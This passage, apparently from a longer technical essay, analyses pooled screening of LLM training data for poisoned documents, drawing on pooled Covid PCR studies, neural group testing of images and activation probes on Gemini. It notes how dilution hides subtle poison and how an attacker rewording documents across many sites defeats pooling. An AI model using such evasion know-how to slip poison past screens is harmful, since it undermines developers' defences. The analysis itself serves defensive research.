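Pooling *k* documents shrinks the bad document's signal by a factor of *k* but the noise by only √*k*. If the gap between bad and clean documents is 6 standard deviations, sensitivity is 75% in pools of 4, 37% in pools of 9 and 20% in pools of 16, and the largest pool that keeps it at 95% or more has two documents. In general, 95% sensitivity requires a gap of about 4√*k* standard deviations, or 40 for a pool of 100.

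Noise that arises after the mixing makes detection harder, because averaging does not reduce it. In a laboratory, this noise is the measurement error of the test kit. If such detector noise accounts for a share *s* of the variance of a single document's score, the standard deviation of the score for a pool of *k* documents is √((1 − *s*)/*k* + *s*) instead of 1/√*k*. The table compares the case without detector noise with the case where *s* is one half. The last column is for a classifier that takes the highest score in the pool instead of the average. All figures assume a false alarm rate of 1% per pool.

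| Pool size | Average, no detector noise | Average, half the variance from the detector | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 4 | 75% | 33% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 37% | 8% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 20% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 4% | 1.2% | 98.9% |

If all the noise came from the detector, a pool of 4 would already be down to 20%. The HIV test is close to this case for clean samples, but it still works with large pools because an average infected sample has about 440 times the antibody concentration of a clean one.

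A neural network gives nearly the same output when run twice on the same input, so its detector noise may be small. But correlated scores have the same effect as detector noise: if the scores of any two clean documents in a pool have a correlation of *s*, the standard deviation of the pool's score follows the same formula. Scores could easily be correlated if the developer fills each pool from a single website. A pool of virology pages would score high as a whole, and averaging would not cancel that out. Keeping a site's documents together can reduce the number of retests, as explained earlier, but with averaged features it could also hide a lone bad document. If the site holds ten bad documents, the pool's score shifts ten times as far as it would for one, which helps offset this.

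### Taking the highest score

Adding clean documents to a pool does not lower its highest score, but it does require a higher threshold, because each clean document is another chance for a false alarm. With the single-document threshold of 2.33, a clean pool of 16 would set off an alarm 15% of the time. Reducing this to 1% requires each clean document to stay below the threshold with probability 0.99^(1/16), or 99.94%, which gives a threshold of 3.23. A bad document exceeds that threshold with probability Φ(6 − 3.23), or 99.7%. In a pool of 1,000, the threshold is 4.26 and the sensitivity is still 96%.

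The developer must score every document to find the highest score, which is the work pooling was meant to avoid. Once every document has a score, the developer can compare each one with the threshold of 3.23 and has no reason to form pools. The developer also cannot recover the highest score from the average. Four documents with scores of 6, 0, 0 and 0 have the same average as four with scores of 1.5 each, but only the first set contains a document that looks suspicious.

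Some detectors lie between these extremes. A probe, a small classifier that works on a network's internal features, can take a maximum over the tokens of a text, but only after the network has processed all of them. A language model given a hundred joined documents might pick out the one suspicious passage, and so behave more like the maximum than the average. Neither calculation can predict how well a particular model would pick out such a passage.

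### Lowering the threshold

A developer who averages features can recover sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. For the idealised classifier without detector noise, a pool sensitivity of 95% requires a threshold of 6/*k* − 1.645/√*k*. The next table gives the false alarm rate at that threshold and the resulting number of verdicts per document when bad documents are very rare. It assumes that a verdict on a pool takes the same resources as a verdict on a single document.

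| Pool size | False alarm rate | Verdicts per document |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.34 |
| 9 | 36% | 0.47 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.62 |

The best pool size is 4, which cuts the number of verdicts by about two thirds. The reduction is no larger when poison is rarer, because nearly all the retests come from clean pools that were wrongly flagged. A perfect test would cut the number of verdicts by 99.8% at a prevalence of 1 in a million.

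Virus tests can loosen their thresholds with less risk of false positives than screens of training data can. Nambiar and colleagues use PCR, which copies the virus's genetic material in repeated cycles until there is enough to detect, so a weaker sample needs more cycles. Mixing one infected sample with clean ones adds a number of cycles proportional to log *k*, and they allow the pool that many more before calling it negative. In simulations without random test errors, this prevented the misses that dilution would otherwise have caused. The uninfected samples in those simulations had a viral load of zero, so they could not push a pool over the new threshold, as a borderline chemistry lesson could in a pool of training data.

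Jaszkiewicz proposes another way to raise sensitivity by using more tests. A negative pool is tested again, up to a fixed number of times, and called positive if any result is positive. With *r* independent tests, the sensitivity rises from Se to 1 − (1 − Se)^*r*, but the probability of correctly clearing a clean pool falls, for example from 99% with one test to about 95% with five. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, Jaszkiewicz calculated that allowing up to five tests per pool would require 22.1% as many tests as individual testing and would increase missed infections by at most 1%. With a similar number of tests, the ordinary Dorfman procedure would have increased them by 675%.

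Jaszkiewicz assumes that the laboratory takes fresh material from each person for every repeat, which makes the results independent. A developer who sends the same averaged features through the same classifier gets the same score every time. Shuffling the documents into new pools between rounds would help more, because the bad document would be mixed with different clean documents, which would change the noise.

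### Estimating the curve from pooled results

Since the formulas disagree so much, a developer might prefer to estimate the dilution curve from the screening results themselves. Yang and Hong (2026), in *Bayesian group testing regression with a shape-free dilution curve*, offer a method for this called BADGER. For a pool of *k* with *j* positive members, they write the probability of a positive result as

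*f* + (Se(1) − *f*)·*F*(*j*/*k*).

The function *F* depends only on the positive share of the pool, so a pool of ten with two positives has the same sensitivity as a pool of five with one. *F* can have any shape as long as it never decreases and reaches 1 when every member is positive. BADGER estimates both *F* and the effect of traits such as age on the risk of infection from pool results and retests.

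That assumption can fail if positives vary in strength. In one of Yang and Hong's test cases, infected people have different antibody levels, and a pool is positive when its average level passes a threshold. *F* is then 0.60 for one infected person in a pool of five and 0.73 for two in a pool of ten, because two infected people are more likely to include one with a high level.

Yang and Hong simulated 3,000 people in 300 pools of five and 150 pools of ten, with about 8% infected. They generated 200 such data sets for each of 21 combinations of the shape and severity of dilution. BADGER estimated the curve better than the best of three formulas with fixed shapes in 11 combinations, equally well in 6 and worse in 4. So a developer loses little accuracy by not assuming a shape, at least with data like these.

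Detecting whether there is any dilution was harder. BADGER includes a statistical test for it, which never reported strong evidence of dilution when there was none. But when dilution was mild, with sensitivity falling from 99% to about 90%, the test at its default settings reported strong evidence of *no* dilution in more than half of the data sets for six of the seven shapes. A developer could therefore lose almost a tenth of the bad documents to dilution in the first stage while the test indicated that there was none.

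More simulated people would not solve the deeper problem, which Yang and Hong prove mathematically. In the simplest case, with one pool size and no information about individuals, the results depend on the prevalence and the curve only through the products

*h*(*j*)·*p*^*j*·(1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*),

where *h*(*j*) is the probability that a pool with *j* positives tests positive. If *p* goes up and *h*(*j*) goes down by just enough to compensate, every possible set of results remains exactly as likely as before. The results are compatible with many infections that the pools often miss and with few infections that they rarely miss.

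The same ambiguity arises with documents. Suppose a developer screens a million documents in 10,000 pools of 100 and, after retesting, confirms 50 bad ones. The classifier may have found every bad document, or there may have been 500 and it found one in ten. The developer doesn't retest documents in negative pools, so both possibilities fit the screening results equally well. In the second case, 450 bad documents go into the training data.

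There are ways around this in principle. The curve cannot decrease and its ends may be known, which limits the range of possible prevalences. Yang and Hong also prove that two pool sizes are enough to determine the prevalence if both can contain the same share of positives and there are no differences between individuals to account for. Pools of 50 with one positive and pools of 100 with two have the same sensitivity under their model, so comparing how often each occurs cancels the unknown curve. This method is useful for infections that affect 8% of people, but it requires pools with at least two positives, which are too scarce when poison is very rare. At a prevalence of 1 in a million, with bad documents scattered independently, 100 million documents in pools of 100 would contain about 0.005 such pools on average.

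The developer could also test a random part of the corpus one document at a time and compare the number of bad documents found there with the number found in pools. This would measure how much sensitivity pooling loses, since the prevalence is the same in both parts. At a prevalence of 1 in a million, though, finding 20 bad documents would take at least 20 million single verdicts on average, which would cost $200,000 at a cent each.

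Yang and Hong simulated pooled tests using hepatitis E antibody results from 6,790 people in a US health survey. They found that ignoring dilution could understate the baseline odds of infection by a factor of almost two. When they generated the data with the antibody threshold described above, every model that allowed for dilution overestimated the odds. They conclude that calibration pools made from confirmed positives would remove the remaining bias.

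To measure how dilution affects a text screener, a developer can prepare pools with a known number of bad documents and count how many pools the classifier flags. The choice of documents matters because dilution hides weak signals first. If the developer plants only blatant examples, the measured detection rate will fall more slowly with dilution than it would for carefully disguised poison.

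## What pooled medical tests show about dilution

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many laboratories put one known positive sample into a pool of negative ones and checked whether the test still detected it. They used PCR and measured the amount of virus in each sample by its cycle threshold (Ct), the number of copying cycles before the signal reaches a set level. Since each cycle roughly doubles the genetic material, a sample with a Ct of 35 contains about a thousandth as much virus as one with a Ct of 25.

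### Pools of 2 to 32

Burtniak, Hedley and colleagues (2023), in *Dorfman pooling enhances SARS-CoV-2 large-scale community testing efficiency*, picked stored swabs at random from the public health laboratory of Manitoba, Canada. A robot mixed one positive sample with 1 to 31 negative ones. The sensitivities below are relative to testing the same samples individually, so they exclude infections that individual testing would also miss. Weak positives are those with a Ct above 30.

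| Pool size | Pools detected | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Sensitivity for weak positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 of 47 | 95.7% (85.5–99.5) | 83.3% |
| 4 | 46 of 47 | 97.9% (88.7–99.9) | 91.7% |
| 6 | 46 of 47 | 97.9% (88.7–99.9) | 92.9% |
| 8 | 46 of 47 | 97.9% (88.7–99.9) | 92.3% |
| 16 | 31 of 37 | 83.8% (68.0–93.8) | 40.0% |
| 32 | 31 of 38 | 81.6% (65.7–92.3) | 30.0% |

The lower figure for pools of 2 comes from a single extra miss and is probably due to chance. The drop between pools of 8 and 16 is much larger, though the confidence intervals overlap. Burtniak and colleagues report no false positives, but every pool they describe contained a positive sample, so the study gives little information about *f*(*k*).

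The last column shows that the test missed only weak positives in pools of 16 and 32. The percentages imply that ten of the 37 positives in pools of 16 were weak, and that the test detected four of those and all 27 stronger ones. In pools of 32, it detected three of ten weak positives and all 28 stronger ones.

The overall sensitivity of 83.8% is an average of 100% for strong positives and 40% for weak ones, weighted by how many of each the laboratory happened to pick. With the same test and pool size, sensitivity would have been 70% if half of the positives had been weak, and 40% if all had been. The 40% figure is very uncertain because it is based on ten samples, and its exact 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%.

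### Why other studies disagree

Yelin, Aharony and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of COVID-19 RT-qPCR test in multi-sample pools*, concluded that a laboratory could detect one positive sample in a pool of up to 32. They diluted five positive samples, each in duplicate, and nine of the ten replicates still tested positive in pools of 32. Bateman, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the dilution effect of specimen pooling*, estimated that sensitivity fell from 93% in pools of 5 to 91% in pools of 10 and 81% in pools of 50. These estimates are close to those from Hwang's formula with a *d* of 0.05.

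The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Even if the ten replicates were independent, nine successes would be compatible with any sensitivity from about 55% to nearly 100%. The samples also differed in strength. The five positives that Yelin and colleagues diluted had an average Ct of 24.5, and none was above 30. Bateman and colleagues matched their samples to the Ct values of 838 real positives, including weak ones. They began to lose samples at a Ct of 32 in pools of 5 and 10, and at a Ct of 28 in pools of 50. Burtniak and colleagues lost no sample with a Ct below 30 at any pool size, so their results on strong samples largely agree with those of Yelin and colleagues.

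Pooled tests can miss many positives even in small pools if many of the positives are weak. Wang, Hogan and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests*, pooled samples as they arrived at a Stanford laboratory, before anyone knew which were positive. In pools of 8, three tests flagged only 72% to 83% of the pools that contained a positive sample, compared with 98% in Manitoba. About 38% of the positive samples were weak, with a Ct above 34, and so was the positive sample in every missed pool that had only one. Many of the samples came from patients being retested during recovery. Each test gave at most one false positive in 64 clean pools.

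In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, the sensitivity lost to pooling depends mainly on the share of positives that are weaker than the test's limit of detection. The simulated test's sensitivity is below 100% even when samples are tested individually, because a very weak sample can test positive once and negative the next time. So some of the misses that such studies attribute to pooling would also have occurred if the laboratory had repeated the individual test.

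*Impact of viral load on sample pooling for reverse-transcription polymerase chain reaction*, a Nigerian study, reports the largest usable pool for positive samples of different strengths. One positive with a Ct of 25 or less was detectable in a pool of 64, the largest size tried. The limit was 48 for a Ct of 26 to 30, 24 for 31 to 35, and 8 for 36 to 40. Studies that leave out the weakest samples will therefore tend to recommend larger pools. *Evaluation of Sample Pooling for SARS-CoV-2 Detection* notes that some earlier studies had no samples with a Ct above 35, which may have made their results look better.

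Laboratory procedure also affects whether a diluted positive is detected. Yelin and colleagues ran 46 cycles, which gives a diluted sample six more cycles to reach the threshold than a test that stops at 40. *A novel strategy to avoid sensitivity loss in pooled testing for SARS-CoV-2* describes a way to avoid almost all of the loss in pools of up to ten. The laboratory adjusted how much sample went into the extraction and how much liquid came out, and got about the same Ct from a pool with one positive as from that positive alone. In contrast, *Population wide testing pooling strategy for SARS-CoV-2 detection using saliva* reports 31 detections out of 32 in pools of 10 but only 28 out of 32 in pools of 20, although its positives had an average Ct of 25.6, about as strong as those in the optimistic study.

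Pooling can also cause misses for reasons other than dilution. In the experiment by Yelin and colleagues, each doubling of the pool size added 1.24 cycles on average, so a pool of 32 added about six. A sample with a Ct below 30 should have reached the threshold by cycle 37, well before the machine stopped, but one replicate never did. The researchers suspected contamination or a change in salt concentration. A text classifier could similarly miss a bad document if something in the neighbouring documents interferes with detection.

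### Putting related samples in the same pool

In all these experiments except the one at Stanford, the laboratory chose how many positives went into each pool, usually one. Real infections cluster in households, so a pool may contain a second positive, which partly offsets the dilution. *Pooled RNA sample reverse transcriptase real time PCR assay for SARS CoV-2* reports that the gap between a pool's Ct and that of its positive members shrank as the number of positives rose, and disappeared at four.

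Wan and colleagues modeled this effect mathematically. In their model, a test on a sample with viral load *v* is positive with probability *q*(*v*), which rises with *v* and is zero for a clean sample. A pool's load is the average of its members' loads. Given the loads, the results of the two testing stages are independent. The model compares random pools with correlated pools, in which close contacts tend to share a pool. Its main assumption is that, however rare the infection becomes, an infected person's contact still has some minimum chance of being infected and some minimum chance of being in the same pool.

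When infections are very rare, an infected person in a random pool of *k* is almost always the only one there. If that person's load is *V*, the procedure finds them with probability *q*(*V*/*k*)·*q*(*V*). A correlated pool may well contain a second infected member with load *W*, which raises the first factor to *q*((*V* + *W*)/*k*) and leaves the second unchanged. Average sensitivity is therefore at least as high in correlated pools as in random ones, and strictly higher if *q* always increases with load.

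As explained earlier, clustering reduces the number of tests per person when pool size does not affect sensitivity, but with dilution it can increase that number. Suppose a test on pools of ten always misses a pool with one positive sample but always detects a pool with two, and that two housemates among 1,000 people are infected. If pools are random, the housemates will almost certainly be in different ones, and the laboratory will use 100 tests and find neither. If they share a pool, it will use 100 pool tests and 10 individual retests, and find both. The number of tests per person rises from 0.10 to 0.11 because the laboratory now detects the infected pool and retests its members.

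Wan and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the positives found per test, counting retests as tests. This equals prevalence times sensitivity times the number of people screened per test. In the example, it rises from 0 to 2/110, or about 0.018.

They prove that, at very low prevalence, correlated pools find at least 1/(1 + *δ*) times as many positives per test as random pools of the same size. Among correlated pools that contain an infection and test positive, *δ* is the ratio of those in which every retest is negative to those in which at least one is positive. If the test has a sharp cut-off, *δ* is zero, because a pool's average cannot exceed the cut-off unless at least one member does. With realistic PCR tests the bound is almost 1, so correlation at worst slightly reduces the number of positives found per test, and may increase it considerably.

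The measure suits a health service that has too few tests and wants to find as many infections as it can with each one, but it suits a developer less well. If 60% of the poisoned documents are easy to find, a screen that finds only those may have a high yield per verdict and still leave enough for the attack to succeed.

### Simulated households and real ones

Wan and colleagues studied how correlation affects an epidemic by simulating 10,000 people in households of realistic sizes over 100 days, with a supply of 40,000 tests. When people from the same community tended to share pools, as they might at a local testing site, the best policy the test supply allowed was to screen everyone every five days in pools of 10. About 3,200 people became infected. Deliberately putting members of the same household in one pool saved enough tests to screen every four days, and infections fell by 22%, to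 about 2,500.

Part of that reduction comes from the more frequent screening. With screening fixed at every five days in pools of 20, there were about 4,400 infections with random pools, 3,800 with community pools and 3,400 with household pools. Household pools therefore had 11% fewer infections than community pools.

*Lessons from applied large-scale pooling* (Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues, 2021) supports this with an analysis of five months of Dorfman testing at a hospital in Jerusalem. Staff pooled samples in the order they arrived, so family members and roommates often shared a pool. At a prevalence of 1.7%, the laboratory screened 4.59 people per test in pools of eight, compared with the 3.96 predicted if infections were scattered at random.

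More than a quarter of the positive pools contained at least two positive samples. With random mixing at a prevalence of 1.7%, about 6% would. Prevalence changed from week to week, which also bunches positives together, but even at the highest weekly prevalence, 7.8%, random mixing would give only about 26%.

The Jerusalem data also show that strong positives help to expose weak ones in the same pool. A single positive in a pool of eight should need three more cycles than if it were tested alone, and Barak and colleagues measured 2.9. Since their test stopped at 40 cycles, they expected to miss samples with a Ct above 37. They still found many of these weak samples, which they call "hitchhikers", typically in pools where a strong positive had triggered the retests.

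The number of infections the pools missed is much less certain, because the hospital did not routinely retest negative pools. Barak and colleagues retested 1,109 samples from 139 of them and found one positive. If those samples were typical, the pools of eight missed about 96 infections, compared with 1,993 found, which gives a sensitivity of about 95%. This estimate rests on a single positive, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 79% to almost 100%.

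### What carries over to documents

A weak positive most closely resembles a subtle bad document, which a classifier barely flags when the document is screened alone. The medical results are a good reason for developers to measure dilution separately for obvious and subtle documents. In Manitoba, pools of 16 missed most of the weak positives, but an average over all positives would have made that pool size look tolerable.

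Laboratories can often accept missing weak positives because people with little virus tend to be less infectious. Barak and colleagues consider a loss of three cycles clinically acceptable in exchange for testing many more people. This argument has limits even in medicine, since more than 15% of first-time positives at the Stanford laboratory had a Ct above 35, and some of those people may have been at the start of an infection. The argument is even weaker for poisoned data, because a document that a classifier detects only weakly may teach a model the backdoor just as well as a blatant one.

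Households correspond to documents from one source, or to near-duplicates, such as a poisoned text that an attacker has posted many times with small changes. Pooling them together could raise sensitivity, and an obvious document could cause subtle ones in the same pool to be retested. Retesting catches the subtle ones only if the classifier flags them individually. The weak samples in Jerusalem were detected when tested individually, but a well-disguised document might not be. A developer who deletes flagged pools whole would remove that document even if the classifier would miss it on its own.

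An attacker who rewords each poisoned document and spreads the documents over many websites removes both the saving in verdicts described earlier and the gain in sensitivity from pooling related documents. The assumption behind Wan and colleagues' result then fails, because the developer can no longer find related bad documents to pool together. If the pools are random and poison is very rare, almost every poisoned document would be the only one in its pool and would therefore be fully diluted.

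In PCR, pooling *k* samples should add about log₂ *k* cycles, so a laboratory can estimate the effect of a new pool size and run a few more cycles to compensate. The rule is only a guide. It predicts that a sample with a Ct of 30 would reach 36 in a pool of 64, well within the Nigerian study's cut-off of 43, but the study could not detect samples of that strength in pools larger than 48. A text classifier has no such rule, and no equivalent of extra cycles that would amplify a poisoned sentence but not the clean ones. A curve measured on swabs in pools of up to 64 gives no numerical estimate of Se(*k*) for documents, even at the same pool sizes.

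## Experiments that mix examples inside a neural network

The medical studies mixed samples in a tube. A neural network can similarly merge several inputs, or the features it has computed from them, and finish the computation once for the whole pool. In *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, Liang and Zou (2020) used Dorfman's procedure this way for image moderation, the task of finding unwanted pictures among those users upload to a website. They tested it on 48,800 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. About 50 of these showed a firearm, a prevalence of 0.1%.

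### Merging by pixels, by features and in a tree

Liang and Zou started with ResNeXt-101, an image classifier that performs about 16.5 billion multiplications per image. On single images it found every firearm and wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other pictures. They then trained it further on random pools, half of which contained at least one firearm, so that it would flag those pools.

They compared three ways of merging. In pixel merging, the network receives the average of the *k* images, a blend in which each picture is faint. In feature merging, the first fifth of the network's layers processes each image separately and turns it into a long list of numbers, its features. For each feature, the program keeps the highest value found in any image of the pool, and the remaining layers run once on the result. If φ stands for the early layers and ρ for the later ones, the output for a pool is

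ρ(max(φ(*x*₁), …, φ(*x*ₖ))),

with a separate maximum for each feature. Tree merging combines the images in pairs, runs a few more layers on each pair, combines the results in pairs again, and continues until only one set of features is left.

With pixel merging, recall fell to 92% in pools of 2 (46 of the 50 firearms) and 64% in pools of 4 (32 of 50). Feature merging and tree merging found every firearm at every pool size tried, up to 16.

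Liang and Zou conclude that images have to be merged in feature space. But they averaged pixels and took the maximum of features, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of using features from the effect of using the maximum. A classifier given averaged features might have missed firearms too, as the idealised classifier missed bad documents in the earlier calculations.

### False alarms instead of misses

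Liang and Zou do not report the pool false alarm rate, but it can be calculated from their test counts. With feature-merged pools of 16, the first round took 3,050 tests and the whole procedure took 9,338. The other 6,288 tests were retests, 16 for each flagged pool, so the network flagged 393 pools. About 50 of those contained a firearm. The remaining 343 were false alarms among about 3,000 clean pools, which gives a false alarm rate, *f*(16), of 11.4%. The rates for the smaller pools can be calculated the same way.

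| Pool size | First-round tests | All tests | Flagged pools | False alarms | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24,400 | 24,634 | 117 | about 67 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 12,200 | 12,980 | 195 | about 145 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 6,100 | 8,356 | 282 | about 232 | 3.8% |
| 16 | 3,050 | 9,338 | 393 | about 343 | 11.4% |

If each clean image had an independent 0.18% chance of triggering the pool classifier, as when tested alone, the false alarm rate for pools of 16 would be only 2.8%. Merging therefore probably causes false alarms, perhaps because the highest feature values from different photographs can combine into something that resembles a gun. Training may also have contributed, since half of the training pools contained a firearm, compared with fewer than 2% of the test pools, and a classifier trained on such a mixture tends to flag too readily when positives are rare. This has the same effect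 as a lower threshold and could explain why larger pools led to more retests but no observed misses.

These false alarms also reduced the best pool size. For a perfect test at a prevalence of 0.1%, Dorfman's formula gives a best pool size of 32. With feature merging and two rounds, pools of 8 were best and used 36.5% of the computation needed for individual testing, while pools of 16 used 39.9%. The published totals imply that the early layers account for about 22% of the computation. Since these layers must process every image, feature merging at this depth could never save more than 78%.

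Pooling would have saved little more computation if firearms had been rarer, because most retests come from false alarms on clean pools. At a prevalence of 1 in a million, with the same false alarm rates, pools of 8 would still be the best of the four sizes and would still use about 36% of the computation.

Liang and Zou saved more computation by adding rounds, splitting each flagged pool into smaller pools before testing single images. With tree merging and pools of 16, this used 26.4% of the original computation, the lowest figure they achieved. Two rounds with the same pools had used 46.1%, because the network wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean pools.

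The test counts also show that errors in the two stages are not independent. With pools of 2, the procedure retested about 184 clean images. At its usual false positive rate of 0.18%, the network would have wrongly flagged less than one of them, but the reported final false positive rate of 0.02% corresponds to about ten. Evidently the network wrongly flags some images both in a pool and alone, which makes it more plausible that its misses are correlated too.

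Perfect recall on about 50 firearms is consistent with a miss rate of up to 7%, the upper end of the exact 95% interval. The agreement between designs adds little evidence, because all of them were tested on the same images. Liang and Zou also left out ambiguous classes such as "holster" and "military uniform", which might contain firearms, so the test may have had few borderline cases. A 7% miss rate would be too high in the example of an attacker who plants 2,500 poisoned documents, where the screen has to remove 96% of them.

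### Overlapping pools that count positives

Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023), in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, object that Liang and Zou tested only 50 different firearm images, each once. They built larger test sets at nine prevalences from 0.1% to 10%. The firearm sets contained a million images, with firearms drawn from 931 photographs, and the knife sets contained 100,000 security-camera images, with knives drawn from 700.

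Their method takes 100 images at a time and forms 50 overlapping pools of 8. Each image is in four pools, and no two images share more than one pool. The network merges features by taking their maximum, as before, but computes each image's early features only once and reuses them in all four pools. It also estimates how many positives a pool contains, from 0 to 8, instead of giving a yes or no. Its estimates were usually within one of the true count.

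A separate program then works out which images are positive. Let *x* be the list of 100 unknown labels, with 1 for a firearm and 0 for anything else, and let *M* be the table that records which images are in which pools. If the network made no errors, its 50 counts *y* would equal *Mx*. Because it does make errors, one version of the program looks for the labels that minimise

‖*y* − *Mx*‖² + *λ* × (number of 1s in *x*).

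The first term measures how badly the labels fit the counts, and *λ* sets how strongly the program prefers solutions with few positives.

If the network misses a firearm in one pool, the program can still find it through the other three. Ghosh and colleagues report much higher sensitivity for this method than for the Dorfman procedure with pools of 8. The Dorfman procedure performed especially poorly at low prevalence, when most bad pools contain only one firearm, which the network sometimes misses.

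That result conflicts somewhat with Liang and Zou's perfect recall, since both groups used feature merging and pools of 8. One possible explanation is that the two networks balanced misses against false alarms differently. Ghosh and colleagues' network wrongly flagged about 2% of clean pools, compared with 3.8% for Liang and Zou's. The training images also differed. Ghosh and colleagues also tried tree merging, Liang and Zou's best design, and found it not accurate enough on their firearm images.

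Testing each image in several overlapping pools could catch more of the bad ones. Suppose each image goes into four pools, the network flags a bad pool 90% of the time, independently for each pool, and the developer treats an image as positive if at least three of its pools test positive. The developer then finds 94.8% of the bad images, compared with 81% for two independent Dorfman stages. Independence is again an optimistic assumption, although the image does have different neighbours in each pool. When Ghosh and colleagues used this rule, sensitivity rose, but at high prevalence the rule wrongly flagged too many images to be useful. False positives would be much less of a problem for rare poison, because few clean documents would share several pools with bad ones.

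The overlapping design used about 61% of the computation of individual testing at every prevalence. On one graphics processor, a million images took about 5,900 seconds to test individually and 3,000 seconds in overlapping pools. The Dorfman procedure took 2,080 seconds at a prevalence of 0.1% and 4,315 seconds at 10%. For very rare examples, overlapping pools would therefore take longer than the Dorfman procedure but have higher sensitivity.

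Both experiments trained the network on the kind of object it was later used to detect, but a developer may not know what a new poison looks like. Ghosh and colleagues tested a comparable case in which only one subject was allowed, such as firearms or cars, and the unwanted images came from classes that were not in the network's training data. They flagged pools whose features were improbable for a clean pool. In the firearms version, they falsely flagged 11% of clean pools of 8, compared with 2% when the network had been trained on the unwanted class.

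### Averages and maxima within one long text

A long text is itself a pool of tokens, and a classifier has to combine their features into one prediction. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers called probes on the internal features of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts with a harmful request placed before, after or among large amounts of harmless code. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

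Let *x*ⱼ be the features of token *j* in a text of *n* tokens, and let *y*ⱼ be the same features after a small trained network has processed them. Apart from details such as the use of several parallel scores, the probes merge the tokens as follows:

- The mean probe averages the token scores: (1/*n*)·Σ *w*·*x*ⱼ.
- The attention probe takes a weighted average, Σ *a*ⱼ(*v*·*y*ⱼ), where the weight *a*ⱼ is exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens.
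- The MultiMax probe keeps only the highest token score: maxⱼ (*v*·*y*ⱼ).
- The rolling probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

The vectors *w*, *v* and *q* are learned in training.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
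| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The short and long attacks used different requests, so the two columns are not strictly comparable, but that difference can hardly explain a rise from 13.7% to 99.1%. The attention probe also failed, although it can give more weight to suspicious tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each received 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, they would still make up only a tenth of the weighted average among 900,000 harmless tokens.

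Taking the maximum preserved the signal from the harmful passage but raised more false alarms. The researchers had set the thresholds on shorter prompts, and a long prompt has many more tokens that could exceed them. A MultiMax probe with 20 parallel scores missed no long-context attacks, but it flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The rolling probe reduces this problem by averaging over a window, so one stray token has less influence.

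An attention probe trained on long prompts did much better than the one in the table. It missed 1.3% of long-context attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.2%, but its training cost 22 times as much. A classifier trained only on single documents may therefore do poorly on pools of 100, and training it on pools of that size may work much better.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms from probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens. Such probes can flag an innocent biology question because it contains an alarming technical term. Their probe averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores. They also trained it to avoid isolated high scores in harmless text. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it detected about 36% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong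 earlier probes. Eight consecutive overlapping windows cover only 23 tokens, so this method could still detect a fairly short passage but might miss a trigger of two or three words.

Taking the maximum token score works poorly when the evidence is spread over the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Mean, attention and softmax probes did best. A softmax probe weights each token in proportion to exp(score/*T*), so it behaves like the mean when *T* is very large and like the maximum when *T* is close to zero. McKenzie and colleagues suggest the maximum did worse because a conversation's stakes often depend on all of its tokens.

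Smaller studies of token features also find that the best rule depends on the task. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tried to detect false statements in model answers by taking the maximum of each feature separately, as Liang and Zou did with images. This beat the mean for all twelve combinations of model and data set, but by only about two percentage points on a standard accuracy measure. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested three ways of finding business topics in text. The maximum was best for social and governance topics, and the features of the last token were best for environmental ones.

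Taking the maximum suits a planted trigger or a single dangerous paragraph, because the signal is local. A document that is dangerous only as a whole could be harder to find this way. The developer could instead average over the tokens of each document in a pool and then take the maximum over documents, but this would lose most of the saving.

### Merging features from separate texts

Some researchers have merged separate texts inside a language model to process more of them at once, a technique called data multiplexing. The model returns a separate answer for each text, so unlike Dorfman pooling, this method doesn't need a second round to find which text is positive.

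Plain averaging would make this impossible, because the average does not record which features came from which text. *DataMUX* (2022) therefore applies a different fixed transformation to each text before averaging. In the notation of *ConcatPlexer* (2023), a later paper on images, the mixture of *N* inputs is

(1/*N*)·Σ φᵢ(*x*ᵢ),

where φᵢ is the transformation for position *i* in the pool. Another part of the network learns to separate the answers again. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points with 20 texts in one mixture and by less than 4 with 40. Averaging can thus preserve a good deal of information about each text when the whole network learns to work with mixtures. The linear classifier in the earlier calculations had no such training and only one score for the entire pool.

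Training a whole large model this way takes a lot of compute. *RevMUX* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the language model fixed and trains only small added parts that merge the texts and separate the results. The early layers process each text alone. An added layer then compresses its features to 1/*N* of their normal width, so that *N* texts fit into the space of one. Xu and colleagues report results on BERT, an older language model, that match or beat two methods that retrain the whole model. They warn that a fixed model can have difficulty separating merged inputs. As *N* grows, each text has less space, and compression could remove a faint sign of poison.

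Errors also increase with the number of merged inputs in *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025), which combines several image-classification tasks. Accuracy was 97.0% with two tasks and 93.1% with eight, so the error rate more than doubled.

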